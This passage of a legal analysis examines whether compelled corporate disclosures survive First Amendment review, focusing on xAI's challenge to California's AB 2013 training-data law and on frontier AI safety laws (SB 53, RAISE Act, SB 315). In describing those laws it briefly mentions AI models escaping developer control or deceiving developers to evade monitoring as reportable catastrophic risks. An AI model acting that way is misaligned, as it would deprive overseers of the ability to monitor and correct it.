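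States can also point out that companies already describe their risks to investors, lenders and insurers. The trial judge in the climate case credited evidence that 82 percent of the North American companies in one sample had pledged to cut emissions. The Washington Legal Foundation answered that one company's choice to speak cannot justify compelling another. That is correct, but existing practice still shows that the burden may be small, since a company that has written an assessment for its insurer can file a copy with little extra work. Publishing the assessment could be more burdensome, because people who expect customers and plaintiffs to read it write more cautiously, and the company may lose a candid internal document.

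4. The state can speak in its own voice. If California believes that glyphosate causes cancer, it can say so online or buy advertisements, as Callahan suggested. The foundation similarly told the Ninth Circuit that California was free to run its own campaign about climate change, and that "The State as ventriloquist is no better than the State as censor."

This objection is strong when the evidence is public, as it was for glyphosate. California could read the studies and explain them without Monsanto's help. A state has much less to say about an unpublished test of a private product, because the company holds the results. Sometimes the public also lacks the company's own judgment. After a refinery explosion, for example, people want to know whether the managers thought the plant was dangerous. A regulator could demand the test results and publish its own conclusion, but the public still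 would not learn what the managers believed.

5. Small steps lead to political confession. The reporting framework behind SB 261 asks companies how directors consider climate issues, whether executives' pay depends on climate goals and what internal price the company puts on carbon. A legislature that may ask all this, the foundation argues, could compel loyalty to any cause by presenting the demand as information for investors. The conflict minerals label, which made companies tie their products to a war, shows that the fear has some basis.

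Strict scrutiny for every compelled risk judgment would cover even the risk descriptions that public companies file with the SEC. Its defenders can reply that securities rules have a long history, or that the descriptions accompany a sale of shares. But California also wrote SB 261 for investors, and that purpose did not protect it. If the judges meant to leave securities filings alone, the distinction between those filings and SB 261 depends heavily on how old the SEC's rules are and on which companies sell shares to the public.

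Intermediate scrutiny suits most compelled judgments about a company's own product better than strict scrutiny does. A state would still have to prove its case, as California failed to do under intermediate scrutiny in the glyphosate case. Strict scrutiny would still apply when a state requires a company to profess a political position, repeat an official verdict or judge other people's lawful speech. Those categories cover most of the cases that worry advocates of strict scrutiny. SB 261 is the hardest to classify because it mixes facts with political forecasts.

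### Two sentences about an AI model

The disagreement is easier to see with two statements a law might require an AI developer to publish: "The model solved 54 of 120 tasks in a test of hacking skill" and "The model poses a low risk of catastrophe."

The test score is a measured fact that others with the same model and tasks could try to reproduce, though it depends on the testers' choices. If they allowed ten attempts at each task instead of one, the same model might solve 78, which would raise its score from 45 percent to 65 percent. The developer would have to publish the test conditions for the score to mean much. If the state chose the test, the developer could object that it measures the wrong skill, but that is an ordinary complaint about a poor regulation, and *Central Hudson* is well suited to such complaints. The score doesn't commit the developer to an opinion about danger, and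 it has little to do with politics.

FIRE would still object. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* treats compelled opinions, facts and even metadata, such as hidden markers in AI-made images, as generally unacceptable. It accepts a narrow exception for uncontroversial facts that prevent deception in speech proposing a sale. That exception might cover the score if the developer advertises the model as secure. Otherwise, FIRE would view a plain number with almost as much suspicion as a judgment about catastrophic risk. That position is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley decision or Smith's remark about measuring risks.

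The glyphosate case suggests a better objection to the score. Solving hacking tasks shows what a model can do under test conditions, which resembles a hazard, but not how likely anyone is to cause a disaster with it. If a statute made developers publish the score under the heading "catastrophic risk", a court could find the disclosure misleading even though the number was accurate. Labeling the score a test result would remove most of that problem.

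The sentence about catastrophe is a risk characterization, and nearly all of the argument for strict scrutiny applies to it. "Low" has no unit, experts disagree about the danger, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their views against. Readers could therefore check whether a developer's reasons follow from its tests, but not whether "low" was correct. A legislature is unlikely to dictate the word "low", but it might make developers choose among low, moderate and high. A developer that chose "high" would be condemning its own product on the state's scale, while one that chose "low" might have to defend the word in court after an accident. Even a developer that considers the whole subject fanciful would have to choose.

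A law could instead require a record of what the developer did, such as "On March 3 our safety team rated the risk low under our own policy, because the model failed these tests." The rating would then be a past event that emails could confirm, though Judge Koh and Judge Smith would probably disagree about it, as they would about a company's existing forecasts. Such a law would not require developers to rate risk unless it also required an assessment, which would bring back the objection to compelled opinion.

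The censorship objection would return if the law also required the developer to reduce the risk. The developer might have to train the model to refuse some requests, and it could argue that the state had made it a censor. That argument would depend on courts treating the model's answers as protected speech, which remains unsettled. The comparison with the children's law is weak if the duty concerns instructions for making a nerve agent, but much stronger if the developer must stop any answer that could be harmful, because it would then have to decide, as the websites did, which lawful things people should not read.

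## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 mostly requires AI developers to state facts about their training data, so a challenge to it tests whether the right not to speak protects AI companies even when the state doesn't ask for their opinions about risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. A federal trial judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had published no decision as of November 28. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, but the case still uses the older name.

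### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Before a developer makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether free or paid, it must post documentation about the training data on its website. The requirement covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining it in a way that materially changes its performance. Unlike the frontier AI laws, AB 2013 has no minimum company size, and an individual can count as a developer. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them too.

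The main part of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which must address twelve topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data furthers the system's intended purpose, and describe the types and number of data points, though they may give the number as a range. They must say whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic data. The list is open-ended, because California Civil Code section 3111 introduces it with the words "including, but not limited to".

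The law exempts few systems. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a system that only detects security incidents. The law also exempts systems that only operate aircraft, and military or national security systems that only a federal agency can use.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the statute through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue over unlawful business practices. Popular AI also reports that the state Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the statute has no provisions protecting trade secrets.

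### What developers have posted

OpenAI posted a short statement, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covering its systems as a group. The statement lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

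Anthropic's first statement was similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that both companies gave broad descriptions and omitted details of particular datasets that they regard as commercially sensitive. xAI included its disclosure in a safety framework dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. The disclosure also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

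Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute topic by topic but is not much more informative as a result. To explain how its data furthers the system's purpose, the company wrote that it wants to create "human-centered AI models that unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". A customer learns little about the data from this, and xAI can cite such answers as evidence that the law does not inform anyone.

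It is unclear whether such general statements comply with AB 2013. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that a single summary of all a developer's datasets may conflict with the law's text and purpose. If a developer bought several datasets from a broker, for instance, naming the broker would not reveal who owned or supplied each one. More detail is possible. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union, covers a single model. But if California officials demanded more detail, they would strengthen xAI's claim that the law exposes trade secrets.

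### Why Judge Bernal refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California first considered whether AB 2013 compels commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, including *Stolfi*, a disclosure can be commercial speech without proposing a sale if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal found that the disclosures required by AB 2013 do this for people choosing among AI models. Before relying on a model's answers about medicine, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

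xAI argued that the law's real target was political. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and claimed that California wanted to influence what its models say by exposing what went into them. Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. He accepted that some people may avoid a model because they think its data is politically slanted, but he thought consumers were entitled to choose on that basis. Nothing in the statute, he wrote, indicated a plan to censor models.

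Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, although he was inclined to think that the required information met the *Zauderer* standard. He did so because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 seemed to him even further from that setting. He also wrote that xAI had proposed *Zauderer*, which is surprising because that test favors the state.

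His caution is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, the cell phone case, the court expressly held that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. A trial judge in California must follow that holding unless a later decision displaces it.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about a model's training data. But he left the analysis unfinished, writing that further litigation might show that high-level summaries have little value to consumers, or that the law demands more than transparency requires. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and he left open what else California might prove. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win.

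The thin record counted against xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticized the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. That criticism applies better to the trade secret claim than to the speech claim. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify the law, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) that a government with that burden at trial also bears it when a court considers a preliminary injunction. Bernal arguably should have resolved doubts about the speech claim in xAI's favor rather than California's.

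The company's other claims also failed at this stage. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) first argued that AB 2013 takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation and hands competitors "a roadmap" for building similar models. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, Bernal found no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy, and noted that a company can seek compensation if a taking later occurs. xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague because it never defines "dataset" or "data point", gives an incomplete list of topics, and refers to data used in "training" in one place and in "development" in another. Bernal replied that xAI used "dataset" with ease in its own complaint and that a list of examples makes a duty clearer even if it is not exhaustive. He left the difference between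 training and development for later.

### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bernal paused the trial court proceedings while the Ninth Circuit considers the appeal, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI has also opened a second front. On April 9, 2026, it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*.

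Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, filed a brief supporting California that answers xAI's arguments one by one. xAI contends that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction, citing the Supreme Court's definition in *United States v. United Foods* (2001). LASST replies that the Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI omitted the word.

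xAI also argues that *Stolfi* does not apply, because Oregon made drug manufacturers report to a state agency whereas California makes developers publish. This distinction has little force, since Oregon's agency then posts the reports online. If anything, *Stolfi* helps California more than LASST claims, because a notice on a seller's website, addressed to the public, is closer to an advertisement than the agency reports in that case.

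xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish the information. LASST answers that cigarette makers have no economic motive to print health warnings, and drug companies have none to list dangerous interactions, so xAI's argument would exempt the disclosures that consumers need most.

xAI's better argument rests on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated reports on content moderation as compelled opinion. Two of AB 2013's topics ask for purposes as well as facts: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. LASST replies that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicate pages or broken text. It is less true of a developer that filtered out racist forums or sexual material, because describing why it did so may reveal its views on what a model should learn. Branum's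 warning about orders to reveal how a developer trains its model to avoid hate speech applies to this part of the law if it applies to any.

Still, AB 2013 names no political subject. A developer can describe its filtering in its own words and in general terms, so Judge Smith's objections in *X Corp.* have much less force here. A developer's reason for removing some data is also a fact about its past conduct, like a manufacturer's reason for raising a drug price in *Stolfi*.

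### The claim of viewpoint discrimination

xAI's motion also called AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement". Any disclosure law is based on content in the sense that it specifies what to disclose. Viewpoint discrimination is a more serious charge, because it means that the government favors one side of an argument, as Colorado did in *Chiles*.

xAI cites the legislature's concern about bias as evidence. Bernal was right that the phrase xAI quoted came from a labor federation, but the legislature's own documents mention bias too. LASST quotes a Senate analysis, according to which transparency about training data was expected to help "identify and mitigate biases". xAI can fairly ask the judges to look beyond the statutory text, as the Supreme Court did in *Sorrell*.

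LASST argues that xAI misunderstands the word "bias." In machine learning, bias often means unrepresentative data. For example, a diagnostic tool trained only on older patients may miss illness in younger ones. In its motion and appeal, xAI treats the word as a reference to political correctness and editorial freedom. Legislators probably meant both unrepresentative data and social prejudice. Still, xAI could reasonably object if the state used the training-data summaries to press for particular political answers from Grok.

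But the statute does not give the state that power. The legal research organization LawAI notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to report on bias or on steps to reduce it. A developer that trained only on conservative magazines would answer the same twelve questions as one that trained only on progressive magazines. Without evidence of unequal enforcement, the claim of viewpoint discrimination looks weak.

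### California's answer and the July briefs

California mainly argues that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (July 15 brief, quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state says they help people compare systems and see where a model's limitations might come from. It also stresses that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

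On July 22 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates for speakers against the government, also backed California. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its brief as supporting a relaxed standard of review, under which xAI has not shown an undue burden on its speech. The institute's support shows that a commitment to free speech does not require strict scrutiny for every compelled disclosure. The brief addresses only the speech claim.

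LASST filed the same day with 28 scholars and civil society groups, including Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and computer scientist Stuart Russell. It asked the court to state clearly that *Zauderer* applies. LASST compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and points out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets in February. The comparison partly supports both sides. A food label lists the ingredients but not the recipe, and AB 2013 similarly accepts ranges and general descriptions. But few food companies regard the names of their ingredients as their main competitive advantage, whereas a developer may have found a useful data source that nobody else has.

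The brief gives many reasons why people might want the information. A bank may worry about copyright liability, a hospital about patient privacy, and a parent about datasets that contain images of child abuse. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes another brief, which adds that keeping training data secret can conceal benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the questions on a test of its ability and so gets a misleadingly high score.

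These are good reasons for disclosure in general, but the summaries posted so far would hardly help with any of them. A parent who reads that a developer used public internet data cannot tell whether it used one of the datasets in which researchers found abuse images. A buyer cannot detect benchmark contamination from a reference to trillions of tokens. So the more California emphasizes how little the law demands, the harder it is to show under *Central Hudson* that the law directly informs consumers. Interpreting the law to require detailed lists would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

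California can still point to modest benefits. A company considering a model for confidential work would want to know whether the developer trains on information from users, and OpenAI's statement provides that information. *Stolfi* also suggests that a state that promises only better-informed buyers does not have to prove larger effects. California's case is stronger when it focuses on people deciding whether to use the product than when it appeals to other interests, such as public health and the rights of artists. The Ninth Circuit has tied commercial speech to a transaction, and artists who want to know whether a developer copied their work may not be customers.

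LASST reports that xAI has dropped its earlier argument that the disclosures are nonfactual or controversial. If so, the case depends almost entirely on whether *Zauderer* covers them. A court that applied *Zauderer* would only have to consider the state's interest and the burden on xAI, which has already posted a summary.

### The argument of November 18, 2026

A three-judge panel heard the appeal nine days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on climate reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's request and cited both that decision and the one on drug prices. AB 2013 fits fairly well with the distinction those rulings drew, because most of the topics it covers concern what the developer itself collected, bought or did.

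The copyright question depends on other people's rights, but it does not require the kind of estimates about third parties that troubled the *Sanchez* majority. The law only requires a developer to say whether the data includes any protected material. For almost any large model the answer is yes, so the developer can answer without checking the legal status of every page in a dataset taken from the web, which nobody could do.

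The judges also had doubts about California's position. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. If the state can compel disclosure of anything that might help a consumer choose, it could perhaps demand to know who a developer's engineers are, what they earn, or how they vote.

*Sanchez* gives California a partial answer, because its limit to facts about a company's own operations would exclude the engineers' votes. But the limit might not exclude the exact weight that a developer gives each dataset in training, which would clearly be valuable to competitors and would interest some expert buyers. To protect that information, the developer would have to rely on the requirement that a disclosure not be unduly burdensome, or on a claim for compensation.

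Skeptical questions at argument do not always predict the result, and the *Sanchez* panel took ten months to rule after its hearing. The November argument concerned only the preliminary injunction, so even if xAI loses the appeal, its constitutional claims go back to Bernal.

### What each possible ruling would do to other disclosure laws

A decision upholding Bernal's order under *Zauderer* would help regulators most. It would confirm that the lenient test covers a posting on a company's website, even if the company has not published a misleading advertisement. Trial courts in the nine western states would then have to apply that test to most factual disclosures about a company's own product.

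A ruling of this kind would do little to protect duties that the Ninth Circuit classifies as noncommercial, such as the climate forecasts in SB 261 or the assessments of harm to children. It would also contradict the D.C. Circuit's conflict minerals decision, and the Supreme Court might take the case to resolve the split. California could win in the Ninth Circuit and then have the Supreme Court adopt a less favorable rule for the whole country.

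If the judges instead agree with Bernal that *Central Hudson* applies, AB 2013 would stay in force while both sides gather evidence. This is probably the easiest ruling to write, since the panel could leave *Zauderer* aside, as the *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* majorities did, or hold that xAI had not proved enough for an injunction.

Other states would then need to prepare a record before passing a disclosure law. Nobody has evidence about training-data summaries comparable to the emissions studies that helped California in *Sanchez*. A legislature could survey business customers or cite cases in which buyers changed suppliers because of what they learned. It might also drop topics that nobody can show are useful. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even intermediate review would give companies a stronger basis for suing and could delay legislation. Ben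 Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave such laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". The delay and uncertainty are real drawbacks, although Oregon won under the same test.

Reversal under strict scrutiny would do the most damage. AB 2013 would almost certainly fail, because California could inform the public in less intrusive ways, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure. The injunction would protect only xAI, but other developers could cite the opinion in their own lawsuits. LawAI thinks xAI's narrow account of *Zauderer* would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as ordinary disclosure rules in finance and environmental law. A state that cannot easily make a developer describe its training data would have even more trouble requiring it to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk.

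A Ninth Circuit panel cannot overrule *Stolfi*, *Sanchez* or the Berkeley decision, so a ruling for xAI would leave in place that circuit's precedents on drug price reports, emissions figures and warnings at the point of sale. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the ruling. Transformer's suggestion that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk is therefore too broad. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined LASST's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low" but that a loss for California would close off a whole avenue of regulation.

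xAI could also win on narrower grounds. The judges might block only the two topics that ask about purposes, or they might accept the vagueness or trade secret claim and leave the speech question alone. Either outcome would threaten other disclosure laws much less, because California could define its terms, drop the two topics or let developers withhold genuine secrets.

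## What the doctrine would leave of the frontier AI safety laws

xAI's lawsuit concerns training data, but judges would apply the same precedents to the three state laws on catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. These laws consist mostly of duties to write, publish or file documents. Nobody appears to have challenged any of them in court by late November 2026, so a forecast has to rely on rulings about other subjects, such as hate speech reports, drug prices and emissions. Those rulings suggest that the states would keep incident reports and basic facts about each model. They could lose the developers' own conclusions about danger, which are the most useful part of a safety report.

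### Thresholds, deadlines and penalties

Most of the duties in California's *SB 53* (2025) apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a frontier model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and definition.

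SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it decides what the framework permits. The legislature found that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, and that some report too little to protect the public. It therefore called for "standardized, and objective reporting". The word "objective" will help California's lawyers defend the law, although part of what the law requires is a matter of opinion.

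New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The Illinois law includes both. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The table compares the three laws, using the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

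| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
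| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

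Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's whistleblower provisions separately let covered employees sue over retaliation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the laws rely more on publicity than on fines.

All three states let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of trade secret claims. They also help a state argue that the duty to publish is not unduly burdensome.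 However, they allow a developer to remove the details that would let an outsider check its reasoning.

New York's RAISE Act requires somewhat more of developers than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's enforcement office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may also write rules that require further reporting or publication. The extra detail makes New York's law more useful but also gives a challenger more to object to.

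### SB 53 duty by duty

No court has ruled on any of these duties. The table shows how existing precedents might apply, and a judge could classify several of the duties differently.

| Duty in SB 53 | What the developer must supply | Public? | Helps the state | Hurts the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Its policy, including judgments about when a model becomes dangerous | Yes, with redactions | *X Corp. v. James* | *X Corp. v. Bonta*; *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) |
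| Justify changes to the framework within 30 days | Its reasons for a past decision | Yes, with redactions | *Stolfi*; the Fifth Circuit's ruling on buybacks | *X Corp. v. Bonta* |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Facts about its own product | Yes, with redactions | *Stolfi*; *Sanchez* on a company's own emissions | Little |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Judgments mixed with test results | Yes, with redactions | *Stolfi*, if an assessment counts as a past event | *Sanchez* on climate risk; *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) |
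| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Mostly judgments | No | *Sindel*; *Full Value* | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024); *Americans for Prosperity* |
| Report critical safety incidents | Facts about past events | Only anonymized totals | *Sindel*; *Rowe* | *Americans for Prosperity*, if the state ignores the reports |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about risk | Nothing; the rule limits what it may say | Not applicable | *Central Hudson*; *Chiles* on fraud laws | Protection for some false statements |
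| Protect whistleblowers | A notice of employees' rights | Only to staff | The failed 1975 challenge to a safety notice | The D.C. Circuit's 2013 ruling on union posters |

The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights, the trained parameters someone would need to copy the model. A challenger in California would compare this list to the categories in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but SB 53's topics concern the company's own operations, and a developer can answer in its own terms. Judge Cronan's reasoning in New York supports California better, although SB 53 requires a developer to adopt a policy as well as publish it.

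*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is the larger threat because the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies form an opinion about harm and then act on it. California has a good answer to the ruling's concern about censorship. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form outside an AI model, so a developer does not have to keep the contents of a public chemistry textbook from its users.

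Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These facts describe a product and would help a buyer choose one, so the requirement to publish them would probably survive even the Ninth Circuit's stricter precedents.

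Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any further steps taken under the framework. The burden is low because developers may put these summaries in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

The assessments are the most vulnerable part of SB 53. California can argue that the law requires only a summary of assessments the developer has already carried out under its own framework, so the summary reports a past event. A challenger would answer that the law also requires the developer to have a procedure for making them. *Sanchez* favors the challenger, because a catastrophic-risk assessment is a forecast. The rulings on disputed science favor the challenger as well. Besides the glyphosate warning, Sokhansanj and Arnold cite a cancer warning that failed because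 scientists were still debating the risk from acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some fried and baked foods.

A less discussed weakness is that a judge could conclude these summaries are not commercial speech, because they inform the public about safety without telling buyers much about the product. An engineered pandemic, for example, is no more likely to kill a chatbot subscriber than a neighbor who does not subscribe. The state would have a stronger argument if it stressed what the summaries show about the product, such as whether the model evades its developer's controls, which matters to any business that lets the model run software.

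**Risk from internal use.** Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, for instance in research. No customer is involved, so it is hard to call the summary commercial speech. The summary is confidential, but in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) confidentiality did not save a requirement that online businesses report on risks to children.

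The state could still win under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and voluntary reports would be no more reliable than in the climate case. Officials also cannot estimate on their own what happens inside a private laboratory.

California could fix the problem raised by *Americans for Prosperity*, the donor-list case, by using the summaries of internal risk it collects. Under SB 53, the emergency office "shall review" incident reports, but the law has no similar instruction for the summaries. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. A state that wants to keep the duty to submit summaries should show that trained staff read them and act on them.

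The duty to report critical safety incidents is the disclosure duty most likely to survive in full. The developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the state keeps the report confidential. These reports resemble the accident reports that two First Circuit judges mentioned in *Rowe* as routine regulation.

The reporting requirement is narrow, however. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and injured nobody, the developer would often not have to report it.

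The rules on false statements and whistleblowers would largely survive a ruling against compelled speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, though some risk remains for statements that are not commercial. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. But SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

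The whistleblower rules mainly protect the speech of employees responsible for managing critical risks, by forbidding retaliation and contracts that silence them. The only statement the rules clearly compel is a notice of the employees' rights.

### If facts stand and judgments fall

If the appeals courts allow states to require facts about a company's own products and conduct, but not judgments about risk, the state could probably still require nine of the eleven items in a large developer's report on a new model. It could no longer require the summaries of the risk assessments and of their results.

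The framework would shrink by more, because four of its ten topics depend on judgments about catastrophe: capability thresholds, safeguards, release decisions and internal use. The other six describe working practices, such as cybersecurity, the use of industry standards and responses to incidents. A court that followed *X Corp. v. Bonta* closely could reject all ten because the state chose the list. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act have severability clauses, which are meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part.

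Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a developer released a model in May. At present it might have to disclose that the model gave useful help with a dangerous virus in tests, that this crossed a threshold in the company's framework, and that the company released the model after adding filters because it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If courts struck down the requirements to disclose such judgments, the public would still learn the release date, the 12 languages the model supports, the ban on weapons research in its terms of use, and the fact that an outside group tested it for two weeks, but not what the group found or why the company released the model.

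They would also lose a way to hold the company to its commitments. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a published threshold is an enforceable promise. If thresholds became voluntary, a developer under commercial pressure could delete them, leaving the attorney general with no threshold to enforce. The ban on false statements would not fill the gap, because a company that says nothing about risk makes no false statements about it.

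Without the disclosure requirements, developers that published frameworks before the law required it would probably continue publishing them, at least for a while, but the companies that the legislature thought reported too little could stop reporting.

A legislature could recover some of the lost information by requiring developers to publish measurements. SB 53 requires summaries of results but does not name any test or require a score. A revised law might require a developer to publish every test of dangerous capabilities it ran, with the date, conditions and score, and leave the interpretation to readers. Readers could then compare companies more easily than under SB 53. But they would still not learn whether the developer thought the model was safe, and developers might run fewer tests if they had to publish every result.

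A defeat in California would matter less if the other laws survived. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. It requires the company to publish its framework on its website, where Californians can read it too. The Second Circuit's precedents are more favorable to the state than the Ninth's, so New York's law may keep the framework public even if California's law is struck down.

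### The Illinois audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the annual audit as the most significant difference between the three laws. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, must let the auditor see unredacted documents, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general also has a right only to the redacted version.

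The First Amendment is unlikely to block a requirement that companies hire an auditor and open their files to it, because that regulates conduct rather than speech. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. That shift could make Illinois' law easier to defend than the others, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without requiring the company to state an opinion.

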